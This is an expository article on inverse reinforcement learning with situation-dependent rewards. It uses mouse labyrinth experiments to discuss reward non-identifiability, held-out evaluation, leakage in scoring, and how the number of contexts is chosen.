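# Testing whether context-specific rewards inferred from behaviour are real

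## Rewards that depend on the situation, and what it means for one to be real

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, animal or machine is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. The one being recorded is called the demonstrator. IRL produces a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each available action in each situation. The scores are chosen so that the recorded behaviour looks like a more or less competent pursuit of high scores. Engineers use IRL to teach robots and driving software tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Neuroscientists use it on animals, which cannot report their goals.

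The original methods fit one reward function to the whole record, but a single function poorly describes a mouse that looks for water while thirsty and heads home once tired. Newer methods therefore fit several reward functions, each active only in its own context. A context is the situation or internal state that selects the reward function (papers also call it an intention, mode or goal). A reward function that applies in only one context is a situational reward.

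Such models usually fit well, and their rewards often look sensible on a map, but this doesn't show that the demonstrator has these rewards. A model with enough contexts can fit any behaviour, and quite different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Further tests are needed to determine whether a situational reward is real, and the choice of test depends on what "real" means.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

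IRL usually models the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the demonstrator is in a state $s$ (for a mouse in a maze, the junction it has reached) and takes an action $a$ (turn left). The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state, and the reward, $r(s,a)$, is the score for taking that action in that state. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a drop of water ten steps away is worth about a third of a drop now, and at 0.99 about nine tenths. The modeller usually chooses $\gamma$. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.99 for mice in a maze, while *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses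 0.97 for the same maze.

The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Some methods define it as the largest $Q(s',a')$ over actions $a'$, and others as a smoothed maximum, $\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')$.

No mouse always picks the best action, so IRL also needs a rule for mistakes. The usual one makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its worth:

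$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Only differences in $Q$ affect the choice probabilities. With two actions, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen if its $Q$ is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if it is higher by 3. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, note that this rule needs no separate noise parameter, because larger rewards already make behaviour more predictable. But this means that an animal that badly wants water but navigates clumsily can be assigned the same modest reward as one that navigates perfectly but hardly wants it.

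IRL applies the rule in reverse to infer rewards from choices. If a mouse turns left on 73 of 100 visits to a junction and right on 27, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so under the rule turning left must be worth about 1 more in the long run than turning right. Part of that difference comes from where the two turns lead, and subtracting that part leaves the difference in immediate reward. Zhu and colleagues turn this calculation into a small set of linear equations for each state. Other methods gradually adjust the rewards until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

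The first example in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) shows that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer a preference from very little evidence. On a five-by-five grid with some puddles, a demonstrator walks once from start to goal by a shortest route that happens to avoid the puddles. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for plain ground. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledge that the walker may simply have taken one of many equally short routes, but the algorithm still infers a dislike of puddles because that makes this particular path more probable.

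### Why the answer is never unique

Infinitely many reward functions fit any record of behaviour equally well. For example, in a task that never ends, adding 5 to every reward raises the value $Q$ of every action by the same $5/(1-\gamma)$, so the differences in $Q$ and the resulting choices don't change. This is why Ashwood and colleagues say they can recover rewards only up to an added constant.

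A much larger set of changes has the same effect. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential shaping. Along any path the additions cancel like a chain of loans: whatever a move grants on arrival at $s'$, the next move takes back. All that survives is $-\Phi(s)$ for the state where the path began, and that amount is the same for every action available there. The worth of each action in a state therefore shifts by one common amount, and the choice probabilities do not change at all. (Adding a constant $c$ is the special case in which every state has potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$.)

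Suppose a corridor has three states, with home at the left end, a junction in the middle and water at the right end. The discount factor is 0.9, and the demonstrator earns 1 for each step that begins at the water. We assign home a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −1 |
| Home to junction | 0 | −10 |
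| Junction to home | 0 | 9 |
| Junction to water | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at water | 1 | 1 |
| Water to junction | 1 | 1 |

The two columns give identical choice probabilities in all three states, so no amount of behaviour recorded in this corridor can decide between them. The right-hand column alone would suggest that the animal values going home nine times as much as water. But the animal collects the 9 for going home only once, and later losses cancel it. The animal loses either 1 per step for as long as it stays or 10 when it leaves, and each comes to 9 after discounting.

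Modellers can narrow the options by restricting the form of the reward. Ashwood and colleagues let it depend only on the state, which excludes the shaped column because staying at home and leaving home have different rewards there. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues let it depend on the action as well, so more shaped rewards remain possible. In each case the modeller chooses the restriction, since the behaviour does not determine it.

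Having several contexts adds more freedom, because each reward can have its own potentials. Home may look bright on the "tired" map and dim on the "thirsty" map only because of the potentials the fitting happened to produce.

### Several rewards and a rule for switching

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues describe a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. When each trip is labelled with its context, the modeller can sort the trips and run ordinary IRL on each group. More often there are no labels, and the modeller has to know which steps belong to a context to infer its reward, but needs the reward to sort the steps.

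Expectation-maximisation, a general technique for data with missing labels, gets around this by guessing and then improving the guess. The modeller fixes the number of contexts, $K$, starts from random rewards and repeats a cycle of three operations:

1. Assign each step to the contexts. Say there are two, "water" and "home", and the switching rule currently gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The mouse then turns towards the water, an action with probability 0.8 under the water reward and 0.1 under the home reward. Multiplying gives 0.48 and 0.04, so the step belongs 92% to "water" and 8% to "home".
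2. Refit each reward by ordinary IRL, with every step weighted by its assignment. This step counts for 0.92 of a step in the "water" data and 0.08 in the "home" data. (Zhu and colleagues draw lots instead, so that the step enters the "water" data with probability 0.92.)
3. Update the switching rule to match the new assignments. If the rule is a table of probabilities for passing from one context to another, the new entry for "water" to "home" is the share of "water" steps that a "home" step follows.

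Each full round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged. The cycle can still end at a mediocre solution, because chance early on affects which steps are grouped together. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best result.

The cycle returns two rewards, numbered 1 and 2, with no names for the contexts. Zhu and colleagues looked at the routes each reward produced and labelled one "thirsty" and the other "tired", but nobody had measured how tired the mice were.

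These models also usually compute the behaviour for each reward as if its context would last for ever, so a thirsty mouse in the model makes no allowance for the moment when it has drunk enough. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) defend this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, using the example of a driver who is taking the motorway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into force. They argue that because the driver cannot plan around the toll before seeing it, the separate rewards do not reduce to one large reward that covers every case. This defence is less convincing for thirst, because a mouse that has been drinking all night may well anticipate being full.

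The methods differ mostly in how they let the reward change. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues group whole trajectories and assume a single reward throughout each one, so a trip to the water and back has to count as one intention. Nguyen and colleagues let the reward switch mid-trip, with a probability that depends on where the demonstrator is.

Dynamic IRL (DIRL), the method of Ashwood and colleagues, adds together a few reward maps with gradually drifting weights, rather than switching between maps. A mouse can therefore be mostly thirsty and slightly inclined to go home at once. Doubling a map while halving its weights leaves the total reward unchanged, which is another reason not to read much into the height of a map's peak.

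Zhu and colleagues returned to distinct contexts in hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). The contexts follow a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the present context, not on the mouse's location or how long it has been searching. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) relax this with a method called SWIRL, which lets switching probabilities depend on location. It also lets rewards depend on the last few states, so that arriving at a water port can be rewarding while sitting beside it is not. Ke and colleagues treat HIQL and the method of Nguyen and colleagues as special cases of SWIRL. However, this kind of memory quickly becomes computationally demanding, since tracking two locations instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

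PRISM, Sheng and colleagues' model, replaces the table of histories with a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory and outputs a probability for each context. In a simulated test, the demonstrator's chance of changing its goal rose by 15 percentage points with every barrier it hit, up to a maximum of 90%. A Markov chain over two contexts cannot store the number of barriers hit, but the contexts PRISM inferred followed that number.

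*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) works in the opposite order, first finding recurring motifs in the behaviour and then deriving a time-varying reward from the weights on those motifs. The second step is feasible only when the states are discrete, so the paper checks its rewards only in discrete environments.

### The mouse labyrinth

DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM have all been tested on data from the same mouse experiment. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage by a tunnel to a maze that forks six times on the way in. The maze has 127 nodes, made up of 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end has a port that gives a drop of water when the mouse pokes it and then nothing for 90 seconds. Twenty mice each had access to the maze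 for seven hours, alone, in the dark and without training. Ten had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at the port. The other ten had water in the cage and a port that gave none. The team excluded one of those ten because it hardly entered the maze, so the original analysis covers nineteen animals.

All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds, and late in the night about three quarters of their runs from the entrance to the port took the shortest possible route. They were not simply following a scent trail. When the team rotated the maze or its floor by 180 degrees for four experienced mice, three reached the true port before visiting the spot where a trail would now have led.

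Rosenberg and colleagues also sorted the behaviour into modes without using IRL. They counted a direct run to the port as drinking, a direct run to the exit as leaving, and everything else as exploring. By this count, the thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and the other mice spent 95%.

The later papers do not all model the same behaviour. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, which also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. They kept 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others, and reported about 4,000 decisions per fit. Zhu and colleagues reused this selection. Sheng and colleagues, following Ke and colleagues, cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 sequences of 500 steps, or 119,000 steps in total. For thirsty mice, the smaller dataset led to two contexts, water and home, and the larger one led to those two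 plus exploration. The selection may explain much of that disagreement, because filtering for similar trips probably discards a lot of wandering.

Studies also code actions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues analysed a record that has an entry only when a mouse reaches a new node, so it never shows a mouse staying put. Ashwood and colleagues sampled position once a second and allowed four actions: left, right, reverse and stay.

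The port's 90-second pause causes a subtler difficulty. A model whose state includes only the mouse's node can't distinguish a mouse at a port that is ready from one at a port that has just given water. A switch from "water" to "home" after a drink could therefore be a change of motive, or it could stand in for a fact missing from the states, that the port is empty.

### Four claims behind the word "real"

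Someone who calls the "thirsty" reward real may mean only that a model that includes it gives higher probability to new behaviour than a model that leaves it out. Scores on held-out actions and comparisons between different values of $K$ both test this. It is the easiest of the claims to support, but it guarantees little about the reward itself, since the two columns of the corridor table predict equally well. Ke and colleagues simulated an animal whose true rewards were known. On a five-by-five grid, it alternated between a home reward and a water reward that it received once per visit. All four switching models they tried predicted held-out behaviour better than a single-reward model did, but only the one with both location-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards recovered the rewards accurately.

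A different claim is that the reward reappears in new data. Refitting on resampled trips or fitting to other animals or nights tests this. The amount of data per context matters, because a context that covers few steps can appear in some fits and not others by chance. Reappearance rules out flukes but not a mistake built into the model, such as a list of states that omits the port's pause, because every refit repeats the mistake.

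Explanations that need no separate rewards, such as turning habits or a missing state variable, might also predict new behaviour and reappear in every sample. If one of them does as well with fewer assumptions, a high score is no longer evidence for a set of rewards.

Inferred numbers most deserve to be called a reward if they govern behaviour even when the dynamics change. A list of habits can describe what a mouse does in a familiar maze, but a reward should also predict what it does after a wall is moved, so the test is to apply the reward in an altered environment. In the corridor example, an algorithm might store the shaped column as scores for actions, with 9 for turning left at the junction. If the way home is then blocked, turning left leaves the animal where it is. The real animal still prefers to turn right, towards the water, but an agent that acts on the stored scores keeps pushing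 against the blocked door and collects 9 each time. The two behaved identically in the old corridor, so observing more trips there would not have distinguished them.

Last, the reward may match something about the demonstrator that an observer can check without the model, such as hours since the last drink, brain activity or, for people, their own account of what they were trying to do. The labyrinth offers a rough check of this kind. In the fits by Ashwood and colleagues, the water port has a high reward for the thirsty mice and about the same reward as an average node for the others. This is the pattern we would expect if the reward reflected thirst, but the port was also dry for the mice that were not thirsty. The difference could therefore come from wanting water or from having found some there. A group of mice with plenty to drink in the cage and a working port in the maze would have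 separated these explanations.

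## Predicting behaviour the model has not seen

A model with enough contexts can fit any record, so the first test uses behaviour that the model was not fitted to. The modeller fits the rewards and the switching rule to part of the record, then uses the fitted model, unchanged, to assign a probability to each action in the rest. The held-out log-likelihood is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Higher values are better, and the maximum is 0, which a model reaches only if it gives every held-out action a probability of 1.

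The number is easy to compute, but its meaning depends on what the modeller held out and what the model may use when it predicts.

### What to hold out

A single step is the smallest unit to hold out, but it is a poor choice in a maze because the nodes before and after it usually reveal which way the mouse turned. Even if the modeller also hides the next node, the surrounding steps show whether the mouse was on its way to the water. Held-out steps therefore test how well a model fills gaps, which is much easier than predicting.

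Holding out whole trajectories tests whether the rewards and the switching rule carry over to another stretch of behaviour. All the labyrinth studies do this. Zhu and colleagues held out 20% of the trips in each group of mice, or about 40 trips per group. Ke and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of the 238 segments of 500 steps and scored them on the rest. Sheng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the same segments into five parts, fitting the model five times with a different part left out each time, and averaging the scores on the parts left out.

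But those 238 segments come from only ten mice. Each mouse contributed about 24 consecutive segments from a single night. If the eighth segment is in the test set and the seventh and ninth are in the training set, the model has already been trained on the same mouse on the same night, at nearly the same level of thirst and with any habits peculiar to that mouse. A random split puts about 19 of each mouse's segments into training, so the test set almost never contains a mouse that is absent from the training set. Sheng and colleagues do not say whether they kept each mouse's segments together. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also describe splitting segments or trips, and do not mention holding out animals. The published scores are best read as measuring how well the models predict new stretches of behaviour by mice already in the training data.

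Related segments also make a score look more precise than it is. If there are $n$ segments, $m$ from each mouse, and the scores of two segments from the same mouse have a correlation of $\rho$, the average score is only as precise as an average over $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent segments. With 24 segments per mouse and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented but not extreme figure), an average over 238 segments is only as precise as one over about 43 independent segments.

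Holding out individuals avoids both problems. The modeller fits the model to nine mice, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every mouse has been held out once. This tests whether the contexts are common to mice, and it gives ten separate comparisons between any two models. If two models were equally good, a particular one would have about a one in a thousand chance of scoring better on all ten mice. A poor score is harder to interpret, since a mouse may have the same contexts as the others but a much weaker taste for water.

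Data from held-out animals can still influence a model through its starting point. For a different experiment, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts, Zhu and colleagues first fitted one model to all the mice together, then used it as the starting point for a separate model of each mouse. This keeps context 1 comparable across mice. In a design like that, a held-out animal must also be excluded from the joint fit.

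The most demanding split holds out a whole context. Hidden contexts are defined only when the model is fitted, so this split needs an outside label, such as whether a mouse had water in its cage. A model with separate rewards can't predict behaviour driven by a motive absent from its training data, but the reward for any context shared by the two labelled groups should apply to both. Zhu and colleagues fitted thirsty and non-thirsty mice separately and found a "tired" context in both groups, in which the mice headed back to the entrance. They could have tested whether it was the same context by using the thirsty group's "tired" reward to predict the other group's trips home.

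### Scoring when the context is hidden

If the context were known at every step, scoring would be simple: look up the probability of the observed action under that context's policy. Since it is hidden, the model has to average over the contexts:

$$p_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the observed action under context $k$, and $w_t(k)$ is the probability that context $k$ is active. The weight $w_t(k)$ may depend on the current state and everything before it, but not on $a_t$ or anything later. The held-out log-likelihood is the average of $\log p_t$ over all held-out steps.

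The forward algorithm computes these weights one step at a time. After scoring an action, it uses that action to revise the weights and then allows for a possible switch:

$$w_{t+1}(j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_t(k)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_t}\, \Lambda_{kj}$$

The fraction is the revised probability of context $k$, and $\Lambda_{kj}$ is the probability of passing from context $k$ to context $j$.

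Suppose the mouse from the earlier example has weights of 0.6 on "water" and 0.4 on "home". It turns towards the water, an action with probability 0.8 under the water reward and 0.1 under the home reward. The model gave this action a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so the step scores log 0.52, or −0.65. The weight on "water" rises to 0.92 only after the step is scored. If each context lasts from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the mouse starts the next step with a weight of 0.84 on "water".

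Ke and colleagues calculate their test score with the forward algorithm. The score also includes the probability of each next state, which comes from the environment and is the same for every model.

Fitting uses a different set of weights. The expectation-maximisation cycle estimates which context each step belongs to from the whole trajectory, including what the mouse did next. This is sensible for fitting, and for the coloured strips in these papers that show which context a mouse was in over time, because a mouse that reaches the port five steps later was probably already looking for water. But these weights should not be used in a score, because they depend on the action that the model is supposed to predict.

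The effect is large even if the only extra information is the action itself. In the example, scoring the turn with the revised weights gives 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.1, or about 0.75, instead of 0.52. The step's score rises from −0.65 to −0.29 with no change to the model. This error can never lower a score, because the revised calculation amounts to dividing the average of $\pi_k^2$ by the average of $\pi_k$, and the average of $\pi_k^2$ is at least the square of the average of $\pi_k$. The two results are equal only if all the contexts give the action the same probability. A model with one reward has no weights to revise, so the error raises only the scores of models with several contexts, and it raises them most when the contexts give the action very different probabilities.

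### Leakage

Leakage is any route by which information about the held-out actions reaches the model before it predicts them. As an extreme example, suppose an animal turns left or right at every step by flipping a fair coin. Without leakage, no model can have an expected score above log 0.5, which is −0.693. Now suppose a model has two contexts, one whose reward makes the animal turn left and one whose reward makes it turn right, and its switching rule receives the current action as an input. The rule learns to choose the first context when the action is "left" and the second when it is "right". Each action then has a predicted probability close to 1, and the score rises to almost 0.

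The model has copied the answer from the input to the output. It has learned nothing about the animal, because there was nothing to learn. Splitting the data by animal would not reveal this, since copying works equally well on an animal with a different coin.

Two checks would catch this error. The first is to add up the probabilities that the model gives to the possible actions at any step, which must total 1. In the coin example, the calculation gives 1 to "left" if the animal went left and 1 to "right" if it went right, a total of 2. In the water example, if the only alternative is to turn away, the faulty calculation gives 0.75 to one turn and 0.73 to the other, a total of 1.48. The second check is to score the model on a simulated animal that chooses at random, with equal probability, among $m$ actions. A correctly calculated score will average no better than $\log(1/m)$, apart from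 chance variation.

PRISM, the model by Sheng and colleagues, may have this problem. In the gridworld and the labyrinth, its switching network takes the current state and action at each step and outputs the context weights for that same step. Scoring that action with those weights would be leakage, but scoring it with suitably updated weights from an earlier step would not. The paper gives no formula for the test score and no link to code, so readers cannot tell from it which weights Sheng and colleagues used.

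There are hints both for and against leakage in the test score. The method maximises the probability of the trajectory given the sequence of inputs, which here include the actions, so the same calculation on test data would give a leaky score. But Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of context in the labyrinth, which makes it harder for the network to pick a new context for each action. They used no such penalty in their gridworld, yet PRISM's lead over HIQL there was small. They also tried a variant whose context probabilities depend only on the previous step, and describe its log-likelihood as "comparable" without giving a number.

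They also tried replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, which can look at many steps at once. With three contexts in the labyrinth, it scored −0.871, the same as a single reward. This hints that a network may receive the action without learning to exploit it. Overall, I think some leakage is likely but may not be large, and the PRISM scores need a rerun with past-only weights before readers can rely on them much.

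Test data can also leak through the modeller's choices. Zhu and colleagues chose the best of their ten HIQL runs by its score on the test set. The best of ten noisy scores is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. They describe no such selection for DIRL, which they ran with the published code and settings. In the two-spout experiment, they also used test scores to choose how many past trials the state should include. Ke and colleagues avoid selecting a best run by plotting the scores of all ten. The usual remedy is to make every choice on a third portion of the data, then use the test set only once.

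### What a good score has to beat

A score means little without a baseline, and the lowest baseline is chance. With four actions, chance gives each one a probability of 0.25, for a score of −1.386.

In the labyrinth that bar is too low, because when the record lists only moves from node to node, the layout alone makes a mouse's next move easier to predict. An animal wandering at random would spend about a quarter of its steps at dead ends, where it can only turn back, and the rest at junctions, where each of the three possible moves has a probability of about a third. A model based only on the layout would therefore score about −0.82 on such an animal, equivalent to a probability of 0.44 per action. Neither Ke and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues include this baseline in their labyrinth comparisons.

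The next baseline is a single reward, which shows whether having several contexts helps. The one after that, behavioural cloning, copies the demonstrator's policy without inferring a reward. It predicts actions from how often the demonstrator takes each one in each state. The last baseline copies a separate policy for each context. It has the same hidden contexts and switching rule as the IRL model, but each context holds a table of action frequencies instead of a reward. Only this baseline separates the benefit of having contexts from the benefit of having rewards.

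For HIQL and PRISM the last comparison would be close to a formality. Both let the reward depend on the state and the action, and a reward of that kind can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. To find one, set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and subtract the discounted value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

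The solver that Zhu and colleagues use works in much the same way, counting the demonstrator's actions in each state and then finding a reward that reproduces those frequencies. Its predictions are therefore the same as those of a copied policy, or of a separate copied policy for each context when there are several. A high score for HIQL or PRISM is evidence that behaviour changes between contexts, but not that rewards explain the behaviour better than habits do.

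SWIRL's labyrinth rewards depend only on where the mouse is and where it has just been. This rules out many policies, so it would be informative to compare SWIRL's predictions in the labyrinth with those of models that copy a policy for each context. Ke and colleagues made this comparison only on another dataset, in which mice wandered around an empty arena. They used 159 records of 300 steps, where each step was one of nine common movements, such as grooming or sniffing. All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out movements better than the two policy-copying models.

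This result is a little surprising, because a table of frequencies can represent any policy that a reward implies. The table can predict behaviour less well than the rewards do only if it fits noise in the training data or if the fitting stops at a worse solution. The rewards evidently helped with one of these problems, but that does not show that the mice pursued them.

### The labyrinth comparisons

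DIRL was the first of these methods to let the reward change in the labyrinth, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this adds little to prediction. They ran DIRL with one to four maps, treating the one-map version as ordinary fixed-reward IRL. Extra maps improved the held-out score only slightly for the thirsty mice and not at all for the others. They suggest the others may have shown no improvement because mice with no need to find water behave more randomly.

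HIQL did better than DIRL in both groups, and its score for the thirsty mice rose clearly when it had more than one context. The paper shows these scores only in graphs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that mice switch abruptly between motives rather than drifting between them.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the two methods differ in more than their switching. HIQL's reward can depend on the action, while DIRL's depends only on the state, and HIQL also had the advantage of using the best of ten starts. Zhu and colleagues found that HIQL was ahead in a simulated gridworld even with one context, when there was nothing to switch between. They credit its exact solver, but its more flexible reward could also be responsible. A cleaner test would give both methods the same kind of reward and vary only whether it changes abruptly or gradually. The test set was also small.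 Ke and colleagues say the selected trips are about 20 steps long, so 40 trips contain only around 800 decisions, all from trips chosen for their similarity.

To compare PRISM with SWIRL, Sheng and colleagues report the following average scores per action for the thirsty mice. The exponential of a score gives the typical probability of an action, measured as a geometric mean.

| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability per action |
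|---|---|---|
| Chance, four actions | −1.386 | 0.25 |
| One reward | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| SWIRL, three contexts | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| PRISM, three contexts | −0.65 | 0.52 |

The difference between one reward and three contexts is larger than the difference between SWIRL and PRISM. The single reward does no better than the 0.44 calculated above for a random wanderer in a known maze. The mice were not wandering randomly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the single reward's advantage over chance may come from knowing where the walls are.

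PRISM's lead of 0.08 means it gives a typical action about 8% more probability than SWIRL does. Over a segment of 500 steps, these advantages multiply to a factor of about $10^{17}$. Large as it is, we can't tell from this factor whether PRISM would also predict an eleventh mouse's behaviour better than SWIRL.

Sheng and colleagues attribute PRISM's lead to its learned memory. But PRISM's reward is also more flexible than SWIRL's, and leakage could account for some or all of the difference. In the earlier example, scoring a single turn with the wrong weights added 0.36. An error of that size at fewer than one step in four would produce the whole 0.08 difference.

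The score can also improve with little change in the inferred contexts. When Ke and colleagues let SWIRL's rewards depend on three or four locations instead of two, while keeping three contexts, the held-out score rose again, but the inferred contexts hardly changed. Someone comparing only the scores would choose the longer memory but learn nothing new about what the mice wanted or when.

Scores from different papers should not be ranked together. HIQL and DIRL used a record with one entry per second, in which "stay" is an action. SWIRL and PRISM used a record of moves between nodes, which has no "stay" action. Both kinds of record have four actions, but a mouse that sits still for a minute adds many easy predictions to the first kind and none to the second. More contexts also usually raise the score, so a comparison is fair only if the models have the same number of contexts.

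### Better prediction without better rewards

In a simulation the true rewards are known, so we can check whether the model that predicts best also recovers them best. Zhu and colleagues simulated a demonstrator that starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and heads for the opposite corner. Each time it hits a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching its goal between pressing on and giving up to go back. If it is still pressing on at the eighth step, it has a 50% chance of giving up. One move in ten goes in a random direction.

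They generated 1,024 trajectories and fitted HIQL and DIRL with one and two contexts, using five-fold cross-validation. To test DIRL fairly on abrupt changes, they varied the setting that controls how quickly its rewards can drift, from 0.01 to 10. With enough data, the setting made little difference to DIRL's predictions. HIQL predicted held-out actions better than DIRL throughout, and with two contexts its score came close to the true model's. HIQL also matched the true timing of the switches, whereas DIRL's estimate of the chance of giving up was too high early in the trip and too low after the eighth step.

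They judged the inferred rewards by their expected value difference, a measure of suboptimality. For each inferred reward, they calculated how much true reward the policy it implies would earn from each state, and compared this with what the demonstrator's own policy earns. The measure is the average squared difference, so lower is better.

For the "goal" reward, HIQL had a difference of 5.58 and DIRL had 2.97. DIRL therefore recovered this reward considerably better, even though it predicted worse. However, DIRL did poorly on the "abandon" reward, where HIQL's difference was 6.39. The "goal" comparison is somewhat uncertain because 2.97 is DIRL's best result across several settings, although HIQL's result also came from a selected run.

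One likely reason for the mismatch is that the two measures weight states differently. The held-out score weights each state by how often the demonstrator visits it. The value difference also covers parts of the grid that the demonstrator seldom reaches, where a bad estimate barely affects the held-out score.

Sheng and colleagues' test with barriers, described earlier, used a similar grid, and PRISM had the best held-out score. The value differences below are average absolute errors, so they are not on the same scale as those above.

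| Model | "Goal" reward | "Abandon" reward |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two contexts | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two contexts | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward, same solver | 2.06 | 6.74 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest difference for both rewards, but in the paper's table the single reward has a lower difference on "goal". The single reward probably does well there because it favours the more common goal and learns from all the data, while the other two models must divide the data between contexts. It does worst on "abandon", where a second context is useful.

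The simulation by Ke and colleagues described earlier fits the same pattern, since only one of the four models that predicted well also recovered the rewards.

Even the value difference is a test of policies, because it measures what the demonstrator would earn by acting on the inferred reward in the same grid. The held-out score is more limited still, because the reward enters the formula for $p_t$ only through the policy $\pi_k$. Potential shaping therefore cannot change the score, no matter how much data there is or how carefully the modeller splits it.

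A poor score on unseen behaviour can count against a context-specific reward, because the demonstrator does not follow the policy that the reward implies. However, if the reward scores well, the result supports every other reward that implies the same policy just as much.

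## Choosing the number of contexts

For the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues chose two contexts, while Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues report three. Choosing by held-out score would give at least six, because PRISM's score was still rising at the largest number of contexts in the published results. The modeller sets the number of contexts, $K$, before fitting, so it needs its own justification.

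### Scores that keep rising

Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM with one to six contexts to the labyrinth data and to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. They used clustering to assign each of the robot's camera frames to one of 2,048 states and each of its movements to one of 32 actions. The held-out scores below are averages over five folds and three random seeds.

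| $K$ | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three contexts for the labyrinth. They reasoned that the task has two obvious events, reaching the water and returning home, which leaves exploration as a third context. They also wanted to compare their results directly with SWIRL, and they describe the score as levelling off from $K=4$. The table does not support that last reason, because the score still rises by 0.059 with the fourth context, 0.041 with the fifth and 0.024 with the sixth.

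They report no levelling off for the robot. They chose four contexts there because with five or more, the segments became very short and the new contexts captured momentary adjustments of the gripper. Yet the two columns have much the same shape. In both, the sixth context adds about a fifth of what the second one added, so either both curves level off or neither does.

Leakage could account for part of the rise, but the score can also rise, or fail to fall, without leakage. Ashwood and colleagues simulated 200 trajectories on a five-by-five grid from two reward maps, "home" and "water", and fitted DIRL to 80% of them. Models with two and three maps predicted the remaining trajectories equally well. They continued with two, which they knew was correct from the simulation's design. An extra map does little harm to prediction because it can duplicate part of another map or receive a weight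 close to zero. The held-out score is therefore much better at detecting a $K$ that is too small than one that is too large. Choosing the smaller number in a tie would have given the right answer in this simulation, but that rule doesn't help with PRISM because its scores are not tied.

### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

Cross-validation, the method behind the table, needs held-out data. Two older criteria use only the training data and charge the model for its size. Let $\log L$ be the total log probability that the fitted model gives to the training data, $p$ the number of fitted parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

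$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log n,$$

and lower values are better. Dividing by two makes them easier to compare. An extra parameter has to raise $\log L$ by more than 1 to improve AIC, and by more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ to improve BIC, which is about 5.7 for a record of 95,200 steps. (Natural logarithms give log probabilities in units called nats.)

AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data. A model fits its own training data better than fresh data from the same source, and in large samples the excess in $\log L$ is about $p$ on average. AIC corrects for this excess, and with enough data it agrees with cross-validation. BIC is meant to select the candidate most likely to be true, so it is the more natural choice for counting contexts, provided that one of the candidates is true or nearly so.

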